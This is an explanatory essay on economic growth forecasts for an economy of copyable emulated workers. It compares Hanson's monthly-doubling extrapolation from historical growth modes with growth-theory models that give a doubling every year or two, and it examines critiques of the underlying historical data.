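# How fast an economy of copyable emulated workers would grow

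## Emulated workers, doubling times and the models economists use

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, defined it as scanning one brain in detail and then building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Researchers still use this definition. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls the result an "em". No one has made an em of a human being, and Sandberg, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called the project far outside current capabilities and possibly not feasible even in theory. But if someone did make one, and running it became cheap, an economy could manufacture trained workers. Forecasts of how fast such an economy would grow differ by a factor of about two hundred.

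An emulation reproduces the internal processes that lead to a person's behaviour, not just the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. This difference matters a good deal to employers, since much of what a skilled worker is paid for is coping with new situations.

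Four properties of ems bear on growth. The first is that an em can do the job its original could do, with a robot body if the job is physical. It need not be cleverer than the original. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that building an em would require a complete parts list of the brain and the rules by which the parts change state, but not a theory of how the whole produces intelligence. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, therefore assumes that nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks.

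Second, an em's skills are part of a file, so copying the em copies its skills too. Today each new worker has to acquire skills, which economists call "human capital", from scratch over many years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described a business plan of training a few ems intensely and then making many copies of the best. He guessed that the first machine would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less.

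Third, an em can run faster or slower than a human brain. Hanson thinks this mostly does not matter for growth, because he estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a person to a million times faster. An em at a thousand times human speed (a "kilo-em") then costs about as much as a thousand ems at ordinary speed, so the buyer gets the work sooner but pays about the same for it.

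Finally, an em needs only hardware, energy and cooling, not food or twenty years of upbringing. Hanson expects an em to spend about as much on renting its hardware as on powering and cooling it.

People have drawn three different forecasts from these properties. Hanson forecasts that the world economy would double every month or faster. In standard growth models, machines that can do human work would make the economy double every year or two. One of these is an earlier model of Hanson's, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises as a jump from 4.3% growth a year to about 40%. Sceptics expect growth to stay near today's rate, or at least far below a doubling a year. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that the global economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", because there are too many political, economic, technological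 and social bottlenecks.

### Doubling times

The continuous growth rate, which is the rate at which output is growing at each instant, equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time in years. News reports usually give the increase from one year to the next instead. The two figures are nearly equal at ordinary growth rates, but the difference widens as growth gets faster, because new output starts to produce further output before the year is over.

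| Output doubles every | Continuous growth rate | Output after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3.0% | 1.03 |
| 15 years | 4.6% | 1.05 |
| 2 years 8 months | 26% | 1.30 |
| 2 years | 35% | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 69% | 2 |
| 1 month | 832% | 4,096 |

The 15-year row is the doubling time Hanson uses for the industrial era. Recent growth has been slower. The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates, the economy would double every 20 to 23 years. The row at 2 years 8 months is the threshold for what economists in this debate call explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as a year in which world product exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes rebounds after a crash.

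The last row is so far from the others because a year holds twelve monthly doublings, which multiply output by 4,096. Hanson's range of doubling times goes down to a week, and 52 weekly doublings would multiply output by about 4.5 quadrillion. Such a pace could not last long on one planet, and Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two. His typical worker, the kilo-em, experiences about 83 years in one calendar month, so an economy that doubles monthly would seem to it to double about once in a lifetime.

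### A bakery

Where growth comes from is easiest to see in something small. Take a bakery with ten bakers and ten ovens that makes 1,000 loaves a day. The bakers are its labour. The ovens are its capital, meaning things that people have produced and now use to produce other things. What the bakery knows, from its recipes to the layout of the kitchen, is its technology. A production function is a formula that gives the output for any amount of the inputs, and for this bakery it could be:

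loaves = 100 × ovens^(1/3) × bakers^(2/3)

The number 100 stands for technology. A better recipe that raises it to 110 gives 1,100 loaves from the same people and equipment.

If the owner buys ten more ovens and hires nobody, output rises to 1,260 loaves. Another twenty ovens raise it to 1,587. The first ten add 26 loaves per oven and the next twenty only 16, because the same ten bakers have to tend more ovens. Economists call this diminishing returns. If the owner instead doubles both ovens and bakers, output doubles to 2,000. This is constant returns to scale, and the usual argument for it is that an exact copy of the bakery should make as much bread as the first.

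The labour share is the part of income that goes to people for their work. If competition ensures that each input is paid what its last unit adds, the bakers in this formula always receive two-thirds of the takings and the owners of the ovens one-third. The exponents roughly match observed income shares. Hanson put wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, note that the share of capital in developed economies has stayed at roughly a third. A baker who owns the shop earns income that is partly wage and partly profit, so statisticians have to judge how to divide it. The International Labour Organization's measure includes the portion of self-employed income that comes from work, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026).

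One more term does a great deal of work in this debate. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of another: if ovens become 1% cheaper relative to bakers, buyers raise the ratio of ovens to bakers by σ per cent. Trammell and Korinek's example of the extreme case is left and right shoes. Their elasticity is zero, since a second left shoe is no use to anyone without a right one. At the other extreme are perfect substitutes, of which people buy only the cheaper. The bakery's formula has an elasticity of exactly 1. Here is what ten bakers produce under other assumptions, with the starting point and the initial income shares kept the same wherever σ is above zero:

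| Ovens replacing bakers | 10 ovens | 20 ovens | 40 ovens | Unlimited ovens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,333 | 1,500 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 1,000 | 1,260 | 1,587 | no ceiling, but each oven adds less |
| Perfectly | 1,000 | 1,333 | 2,000 | no ceiling, and each oven adds the same |

When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits how much can be produced. The bakery in the second row can't make more than 1,500 loaves, however many ovens it has. The scarce input also earns a larger share of the income. With 40 ovens and σ = 0.5, the bakers' share rises from 67% to 89%. Trammell and Korinek describe the same effect with food, which took up a larger part of people's income when it was much scarcer.

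### Why growth is slow today

The world economy could add machines much faster than it can add workers. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that factories need a few weeks to a few months to double physical capital. The workforce grows only as fast as people have and educate children. If machines multiplied at the factories' pace, they would soon stand idle because there would be no one to run them.

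In a newer version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey the evidence and put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today at no more than 1, which corresponds to the middle rows of the table, not the last. The earlier version also argues from income shares. If growth came mainly from accumulating capital and σ were below 1, capital's share of income should have shrunk towards zero, but it has stayed near a third. Technology has kept capital and labour in balance by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. A better recipe is useful however many bakers there are, doesn't wear out, and can be used in a second bakery without leaving less for the first. The view that long-run growth comes from innovation is now close to textbook doctrine, and the Royal Swedish Academy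 of Sciences (2025) awarded that year's economics prize to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for explaining how innovation drives growth.

Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, recalls that before industry the scarce input was land rather than labour. People could multiply fast enough to fill whatever land there was, so labour was cheap and land was the most valuable thing to own. Then machines and new technology made land matter less, labour became the scarce input, and wages rose with living standards, about twentyfold in the advanced economies. Korinek, like most economists who work on this question, is writing about artificial intelligence, but the models apply equally to ems because they don't depend on where a machine got its abilities.

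### What changes when factories can make workers

Suppose the bakery can buy bakers the way it buys ovens, each one a computer with robot arms running a copy of an excellent baker. Ovens and bakers now double together, and each doubling of both doubles the bread. With the recipe unchanged, ten doublings of both multiply output by 1,024, compared with about 10 if only the ovens double.

An economy as a whole has to make its own equipment, so its growth rate depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment can produce in a year, and on how much of its output people set aside for that purpose. Economists call this an AK model, because output is capital, K, multiplied by a constant, A. Trammell and Korinek observe that when machines can fully replace workers, A is simply the number of machines a machine can build in a year. Suppose a dollar's worth of equipment, including emulated workers,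 produces a dollar's worth of goods a year, and half of this goes into more equipment. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 17 months. For it to double every month at the same saving rate, each dollar of equipment would have to produce nearly 17 dollars' worth of goods a year. This difference in productivity accounts for most of the gap between Hanson's forecast and the doubling time of a year or two in the standard models.

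Hanson's blog post attributes the whole jump to factories making labour, but he has not always relied so heavily on this one mechanism. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that making and retiring workers on demand "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". Quadrupling a growth rate of 4.6% still leaves a doubling time of almost four years. He expected the rest of the increase to come from the falling cost of computers, which would make each new worker cheaper than the last, and from faster improvement in computers as more people used and studied them.

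Trammell and Korinek have the labour share of income falling to zero, while Hanson expects the fraction of world income paid as wages to rise. They differ mostly because Hanson counts ems as workers who earn wages, while Trammell and Korinek count any machine that does human work as capital. Under either definition, biological humans earn very little of total income by working, and the growth rate is the same.

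All of this assumes that a bakery needs only ovens and bakers. A real one also needs flour, a site, a permit and customers, and if the owner can't double one of these, diminishing returns come back. Caplan's bottlenecks are objections of this kind. How much a fixed input slows growth depends on its share of income and, once again, on the elasticity σ. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5%. With a share of 5% and a σ of 1, ten doublings of everything else would still multiply output by about 724, compared with 1,024 if nothing were fixed, so the bottleneck would be slight. With σ below 1, the fixed input's share grows as everything else becomes plentiful, and the input eventually stops growth altogether, however small its share was at the start.

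## The case from history for a doubling every month or faster

The forecast of a monthly doubling predates Hanson's book about ems and began as an observation about economic history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) suggested that the world economy might switch within about fifty years to faster growth, "with a doubling time between one month and four years". He reasoned that past growth looked like a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, each much faster than the one before. If the next jump is about as large as the earlier ones, the doubling time would fall from years to weeks.

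The historical argument estimates only the size of the jump, whatever its cause, and the estimate is only as reliable as the history behind it. Hanson proposes ems as the cause and defends that proposal on other grounds, including how fast factories can copy themselves.

### Two million years in 54 numbers

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised at the end of 2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product covering two million BC to 2000. Nearly all the estimates come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998).

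No one measured world product before modern times, so Brad De Long, an economist at Berkeley, estimated it by multiplying population by a guess at output per person. For the years from 1820, he used income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. In Maddison's data up to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relation held before 1820 and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth, so all his world product figures before 1820 depend on population estimates.

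The prehistoric population estimates are the least reliable. De Long took his from a single 1960 article, which Hanson regarded as speculation. Hanson replaced them with two estimates from a newer human genetics study, of about ten thousand people in two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two numbers and a figure of four million people for 10,000 BC determine the growth rate calculated for the entire hunting era.

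The modern figures also depend on a rough adjustment. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for this, he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth of output per person since 1800 by a further four. World product doubled every 15.0 years between 1950 and 2000 with this adjustment, and every 17.7 years without it. The factor alarmed Hal Finney, a programmer who commented on an early draft of Hanson's paper. In *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), he wondered how meaningful it was to estimate world product over millennia at all. When De Long reprinted the series in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that it was time for an update because his thinking had changed on a number of issues.

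### Two ways to fit the curve

Hanson's simpler model treats world product as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest dominates at first because it started biggest, and faster ones overtake it in turn. A sum of four such economies fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. But one of the four, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no era that Hanson could name. It seemed to be needed only because industrial growth built up more gradually than a plain sum allows.

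So he tried three terms and a more flexible way of joining them. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, the total is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

This is a constant-elasticity formula, like the one behind the σ = 0.5 row in the bakery table. When a is 1, it is the plain sum. A larger a makes the changeover more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode.

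The best fit has a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming. Hanson thinks a sharp change makes sense there, because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. The change from farming to industry was more gradual, with a = 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farming with better technology, so the two grew together for longer. The fit's average error is 1.7%. Hanson prefers this fit, although with the same number of free parameters it reduces the total squared error by only 8.5%.

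| Mode | Doubling time, three joined terms | Speed-up on the previous mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Speed-up on the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 860 years | 267 times |
| Unnamed | | | 58 years | 15 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 15 years | 4 times |

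The top row shows growth in brain size rather than economic output. Hanson worked out from the fossil record how fast the largest animal brain has grown since animals became common about 550 million years ago, and he treats this as the growth mode that came before people.

The 6.3 years in the bottom row looks like a mistake, since the world economy has never doubled that fast. Finney said at the time that 15 or even 58 years seemed more reasonable. Hanson (2000) replied on the same mailing list that the world is still in the middle of the changeover from farming to industry, when growth is only half of what it will be at the end. In the fit, the midpoint falls in 2020. But because a is only 0.094, industry's weight in the formula does not reach nine-tenths until about 2230. The preferred forecast therefore starts from a growth rate that the model places two centuries in the future.

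### From past speed-ups to a forecast

To make a forecast, Hanson assumes the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three factors in the preferred fit gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The other fit gives a much wider range. Its four factors, applied to 15 years, predict doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The 1-year and 4-year predictions arise because the fit's 58-year term splits the industrial revolution into two small steps. Treating it as a single step from 860 years to 15 replaces both with one prediction of about three months. The width of the forecast therefore depends largely on whether one counts the industrial revolution as one step or two, and the two fits describe the data almost equally well.

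In the December 2000 version of the paper, Hanson shortened the doubling time from the May version's weeks to one "measured in days, not years", but he was more cautious about whether such growth would occur. He wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" that such a mode might appear within a century, whereas in May he had found the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely "hard to escape".

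He had less evidence for the date of the next transition. If the industrial era ends after multiplying world product as much as hunting or farming did, the preferred fit puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. If one instead counts how much each mode's own term grew while it dominated, the dates are 2067 and 2075, or 2120 by comparison with animal brains. The four-term fit gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

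Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted in 1900, using only the data up to then. The sum of four exponentials forecast that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in De Long's series. The preferred fit forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial changeover in 2060. Its final doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data, and Hanson concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. The 35-fold forecast is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing the twentieth century, and because world product grew only 19-fold without De Long's adjustment for new goods.

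A fairer test is to apply Hanson's method in 1700, when the economy doubled about every 909 years and had sped up only once, by a factor of 246. The method would have forecast a new mode with a doubling time of about 3.7 years. The observed doubling time was 15 years, four times as long, but the forecast would still have been far better than assuming that the growth rate would stay the same. This result is the most persuasive part of the argument, and Hanson similarly says that predictions of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic to the people living before them.

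### Where the month comes from

Hanson's main growth estimate became somewhat slower over the years. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the economy to enter a mode within a century or so in which it "doubles every month or faster". *The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month as its working estimate, so the year or two that Hanson gives the em era would include 12 to 24 doublings.

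A doubling time of a month is longer than any of the three answers from the preferred fit, but it is about what one gets by starting from observed growth. The table repeats Hanson's calculation with different values for the present doubling time. The first row uses his own value, the second uses the pace of 1950 to 2000 in De Long's series, and the third uses 21 years, roughly the pace of the past two years.

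| Present doubling time | If the next speed-up matches hunting to farming | If it matches brains to hunting | If it matches farming to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 1.3 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 21 years | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 25 weeks |

The last column changes fastest because slower growth today is both a lower starting point and makes the industrial revolution a smaller speed-up. The longest doubling time in the table is about half a year, still well below the year or two in the standard growth models. If the past speed-ups are a good guide, the monthly estimate holds up under fairly large changes to the inputs.

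### Two transitions as a sample

Past speed-ups in growth may be a poor guide to the next one, because there have been only two. If speed-ups are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the past two, by factors of 246 and 144, give a standard 95% prediction interval for the new doubling time of 50 minutes to 12 years. Counting the step from animal brains to hunting as a third draw narrows the interval to between three days and eight weeks. Nearly all of the apparent precision therefore comes from comparing the size of animal brains with the size of the human population, and Hanson himself says these do not translate very directly into one another.

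The three factors agree partly because of the choice of data. The draft that Finney quoted still used the older prehistoric estimates, and its preferred fit had an extra mode before hunting, which doubled every 1.4 million years. The hunting mode in that fit doubled every 130,000 years, only about ten times faster. Speeding up the 6.3-year doubling time by the same factor gives seven months. When Hanson replaced the prehistoric estimates, the extra mode disappeared, while the farming and industry rows hardly changed. His new estimates may well be better, but the forecast is not precise if revising the Stone Age population can remove a seven-month answer.

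### Slower growth since the 1960s

Growth has also slowed in recent decades. In De Long's series, world product grew at 5.7% a year in the late 1960s and 4.0% in the late 1990s, and growth has slowed further since. The writer Magnus Vinding argues that this is unprecedented. Apart from rare fluctuations, he points out, the economy had always grown faster after three doublings, but after the three since 1965 it was growing about half as fast. He takes this as a hint that humanity's fastest growth may already be in the past, though he grants that it does not rule out another growth mode.

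"Unprecedented" slightly overstates the case. On De Long's figures, world product doubled more than three times between 3000 and 200 BC, then grew over the next thousand years at little more than half the pace of the fourth millennium BC. These figures are unreliable, as are all the others in the comparison. Hanson's theory also doesn't require growth to speed up every few doublings, since the farming mode went through more than seven without speeding up.

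The slowdown does count against the preferred fit, which has growth still rising. By its formula, the world economy should have been growing about 5.5% a year in 2020, and faster after that. World product should have increased about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Measurement may explain some of the gap. Continuing De Long's allowance for new goods at its late-twentieth-century pace raises the increase to about 2.3-fold, which is close to the 2.4-fold implied by a steady 15-year doubling but still short of 2.7. Hanson's answer to Finney, that the world was only halfway through a changeover to faster growth, was reasonable in 2000, but growth since then has not supported it.

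### One long acceleration instead

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reads the same kind of data in another way. There are no modes in his model, only a tendency for growth to speed up as the economy gets bigger. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, it is

growth rate = s × (world product)^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. Anything above zero makes growth accelerate. Using world product since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by 46%, and so takes only 68% as long as the doubling before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6, and the entire infinite series is over in 63 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, working from De Long's data, found exponents in the same region, about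 0.5 to 0.75.

Roodman's fitted model predicts that output will become infinite, with a median year of 2047 and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens. Infinite output is impossible, and Roodman does not take the prediction literally. He reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could take off or collapse.

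Curves that reach infinity at a finite date have a poor record of predicting that date. The first famous one, by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in 1960, predicted that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Hanson's best fit reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, against less than 2% for his growth modes. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years.

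Hanson's idea and Roodman's both allow for a monthly doubling. In Hanson's, the economy settles at that pace for a while, whereas on Roodman's curve growth only passes through it, about three months before the curve goes to infinity. A forecaster who accepts Roodman's curve has no reason to single out a monthly doubling, or to expect an em economy to have any characteristic doubling time.

The farming era ought to decide between Hanson's model and Roodman's, since it was long and Hanson treats its growth rate as constant. De Long's series seems to fit Hanson's model better. World product doubled about every 870 years between 4000 BC and the year 1, and about every 900 years from then until 1500. It grew 24-fold over the first period, so by Roodman's equation growth should have been nearly six times as fast at the end of that period as at the beginning. Roodman accepts that acceleration may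 come in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, world product in 1820 was surprisingly high compared with the model's predictions.

For population figures before 1500, economists rely heavily on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. McEvedy and Jones defended their total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted an exponential curve better. If the curve helped them choose their figures, those figures can't be used as evidence for it.

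Ben Garfinkel makes a similar complaint in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced the standard population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC back to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an old book, and he found very little support for a steady acceleration before the industrial revolution. When he regressed population growth on population up to 1700, the confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject plain exponential growth. He calls Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to Roodman's model, but he doesn't quite believe in them either. The alternative he finds most likely is that growth was irregular within each era, with a rough limit on how fast it could go.

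Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated this with Garfinkel, thinks continuous acceleration is more likely. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, yet he thinks it fits the years after 1500 terribly. He also argues that if population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have meant 13,000-fold growth. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But the population in the year 1 is uncertain. If it was higher, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives only about 100-fold growth.

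Hanson's theory has growth speeding up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He welcomed as support archaeological reports that people were making stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than had been thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had many features of later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but not against Roodman's model, in which growth also builds up gradually. They also don't show how large the next speed-up would be.

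Both sides of the debate can conclude little more from the historical record than that growth has changed enormously before and could do so again. That is still some evidence against the common assumption that the future will look like the last century. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano summed up his conclusion from historical extrapolation about a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", and said he therefore mostly looks at what is happening in technology.

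## The case from growth theory for a doubling every year or two

Growth theory gives a forecast without relying on prehistoric population figures. An economist writes down how inputs combine into output, lets machines do the work of people, and calculates how fast the resulting economy can grow. Hanson did this in 2001 with cautious numbers and got a doubling every 18 months, compared with every month in his later book *The Age of Em*. Bolder numbers can produce a monthly doubling in the same model, but only because the model assumes that factories and computers can be built instantly.

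### Hanson's model of 2001

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard textbook model and changed it as little as he could. His machine workers may be AI programs or ems, which he then called "uploads". World output in a year is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is every other kind of capital, including education and training, and A is the general level of technology. This is the bakery's formula with one more input. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The bakery's exponents added up to 1, but Hanson's add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7. He assumed these diminishing returns on purpose, because without them growth would keep accelerating and there would be no steady rate to calculate.

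Labour is the sum of humans, H, and machine workers, U:

L = H + U

The plus sign means that one machine worker can replace one person. Ordinary computers have a separate term because they do different jobs from people, and so make people's work more valuable.

All computers have the same price, which falls at a constant rate. The cost of owning one is therefore the interest on the money tied up in it plus its loss in value. Suppose the interest rate is 7% and prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. A machine worker priced at $1 million would have to earn about $420,000 a year to cover these costs, so nobody builds one. At $100,000, it has to earn only $42,000. From then on, investors keep building machine workers as long as they earn their cost, which pulls wages down along with computer prices.

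The switch would come eventually even if computers stopped getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek note that if a machine able to do all work is possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. In their version of the model, this happens when capital per human worker exceeds half the price of a machine worker, if capital earns a third of income. The United States had about $390,000 of capital per worker in 2019, according to figures Erdil and Besiroglu collected. A machine worker would therefore have paid for itself that year if it cost less than about $780,000 and lasted as long as other capital. Computers wear out much sooner, so the actual price threshold is lower.

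Once prices and populations change at constant rates, output settles into steady growth:

growth of Y = (growth of A + a × growth of H + c × rate at which P falls) / (1 − β − c)

Here a is the exponent on work that people do, and c is the exponent on work that computers of all kinds do. The switch changes a from α to zero and c from γ to α + γ. It therefore moves all of labour's weight from the slowly growing human population to computers, which get cheaper fast. The division allows for reinvestment, since extra output pays for extra capital, which makes more output.

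Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with the population growing 1.5% a year, general technology improving 1% a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Before the switch, the numerator is 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%, or 2.07%. After the switch, it is 1% + 0.27 × 34.7%, or 10.4%.

| | People do the work | Machines do all the work | People keep a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
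| Sum on top | 2.07% | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| Divided by | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Growth a year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

The last column allows for customers who insist on a human. Hanson suggests that being served by a real person might carry status, and he lets the human exponent fall to 0.05 instead of zero. Growth is then a third slower than with an exponent of zero, but still seven times faster than before.

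### How firm the 18 months is

Falling computer prices account for nine-tenths of the 10.4%. If they stopped falling, growth after the switch would be 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3%, the same rate as before the switch. In this model, copyable workers speed up growth mainly because a quarter of the economy's inputs start to improve at the pace of computer hardware. If computer prices halved about every two and a half years, a more recent figure cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, the economy would still double in a little under two years.

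The price trend could also speed up. Hanson assumes that technology progresses at a constant rate however large the economy becomes, so his estimate is probably too low. When he instead lets technology improve with production experience, growth accelerates without limit after machines have taken over only a small part of human work.

Other assumptions make the model's growth too fast. It assumes that capital is ready to use as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out. It also assumes that investors supply as much capital as is profitable. With Hanson's example preferences and a discount rate of 3% a year, this would require people to invest about 73% of output after the switch, compared with 31% before it.

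Diminishing returns have a strong effect in the other direction. Hanson raised all three exponents by a fifth and lowered the growth of general technology so that the economy before the switch looked the same. The new doubling time was less than six months. The table extends his calculation.

| Exponents add up to | Doubling time before the switch | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 16 years | 18 months |
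| 0.92 | 16 years | 5.5 months |
| 0.95 | 16 years | 3.5 months |
| 0.986 | 16 years | 1 month |

Every row has the same growth before the switch, so economists can't use the past century's growth rate to identify the right one. The figure of 18 months comes from a deliberately cautious choice, and Hanson's model can produce a monthly doubling with different exponents. But it does so only because it assumes that everything is built instantly, which is harmless when an economy doubles every 16 years but a poor assumption when it doubles in less time than it takes to build a factory.

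In 2001 the historical argument seemed to support the model. Hanson cited his projection of past trends, which predicted a change to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without the change. This counts against the projection's timing but is little evidence against the model, which doesn't predict when machine workers will arrive.

### Capital that reproduces itself

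If the exponents add up to 1 and machines can do all the work, falling computer prices are no longer necessary for fast growth. This is the AK model. Each year the economy adds a fraction s of its output to its capital and loses a fraction d of its capital to wear and tear, so

change in K = sAK − dK

doubling time = ln 2 / (sA − d)

where A now means the value of output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. With A at 1.5, a saving rate of 30% and depreciation of 10%, the economy grows 35% a year and doubles in two years.

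For capital to double every month, sA − d must be about 8.3 per year. The economy must then add new capital, beyond replacing what wears out, at a pace that would match its existing stock in about six weeks if the pace stayed constant. The doubling takes only a month because new capital immediately starts helping to produce more. The requirement applies to capital on average, so producing computers quickly is not enough if the power stations, mines and chip factories behind them take years to build.

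Trammell and Korinek write the case in which machines replace people perfectly as

Y = AK + BL

where B is what a person can produce. As machines multiply, the second term becomes a rounding error. If A also improves from year to year, growth has no steady rate. Their illustration is of robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

Machines do not have to be perfect replacements for workers for this to happen. If the elasticity of substitution σ is above 1, output per machine falls as machines come to outnumber people, but it levels off above zero, and the economy then behaves like an AK economy. That level may be very low, however. With σ at 2 and capital earning a third of income today, output per dollar of capital would eventually fall to a ninth of what it is now, far too little for fast growth. Trammell and Korinek therefore make an exception for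 cases where machines replicate slowly. Ems avoid this difficulty better than most machines, since an em can by definition do what its original could do.

Growth could also be very uneven. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which machines can make machines without help, but consumer goods and services still need people, and σ is exactly 1. The growth rate of consumption is then the growth rate of the machine stock multiplied by capital's share in making consumer goods. If that share is a third and the machines double every year, consumption doubles every three years. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it holds only at that value of σ, but it shows how measured capital could grow much faster than the consumption households would notice.

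### Inputs that nobody can build

Even an economy of ems has to stand somewhere. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in adding a fixed input with σ equal to 1, which they call land for short. Steady growth is then

growth of Y = growth of A / (1 − share of reproducible inputs)

where A is again the general level of technology. With a land share of 5%, the reproducible inputs have a share of 95%. If technology improves by 1% a year, output first rises by 1%. Capital then rises by the same 1% and adds 0.95% to output, which pays for capital that adds another 0.90%, and so on. The whole series adds up to 20% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years. The same technology growth gives only 1.5% a year when capital's share is a third and the number of workers doesn't change.

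That thirteenfold increase is large, but 20% a year is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth and far below a monthly doubling, which would need technology to improve by 42% a year. Hanson's model with the same 5% missing gives a doubling every three and a half months. The difference again comes from the price of computers. When computers do a third of the economy's work and halve in price every two years, they add the equivalent of about 11.5 percentage points to the yearly growth of technology.

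The economy would also approach the 20% rate very slowly. Suppose people save a constant share of output, nothing wears out, and machines can at first reproduce fast enough to double the economy every year. With the same 5% land share and 1% technology growth, the economy would still be doubling every 15 months a decade later. If it began by doubling every month, it would be doubling about every six weeks a year later. A fixed input of this kind is therefore a weak objection to Hanson's forecast if the em era lasts only a year or two. An input that other inputs can't easily replace, with σ well below 1, would be a much stronger objection.

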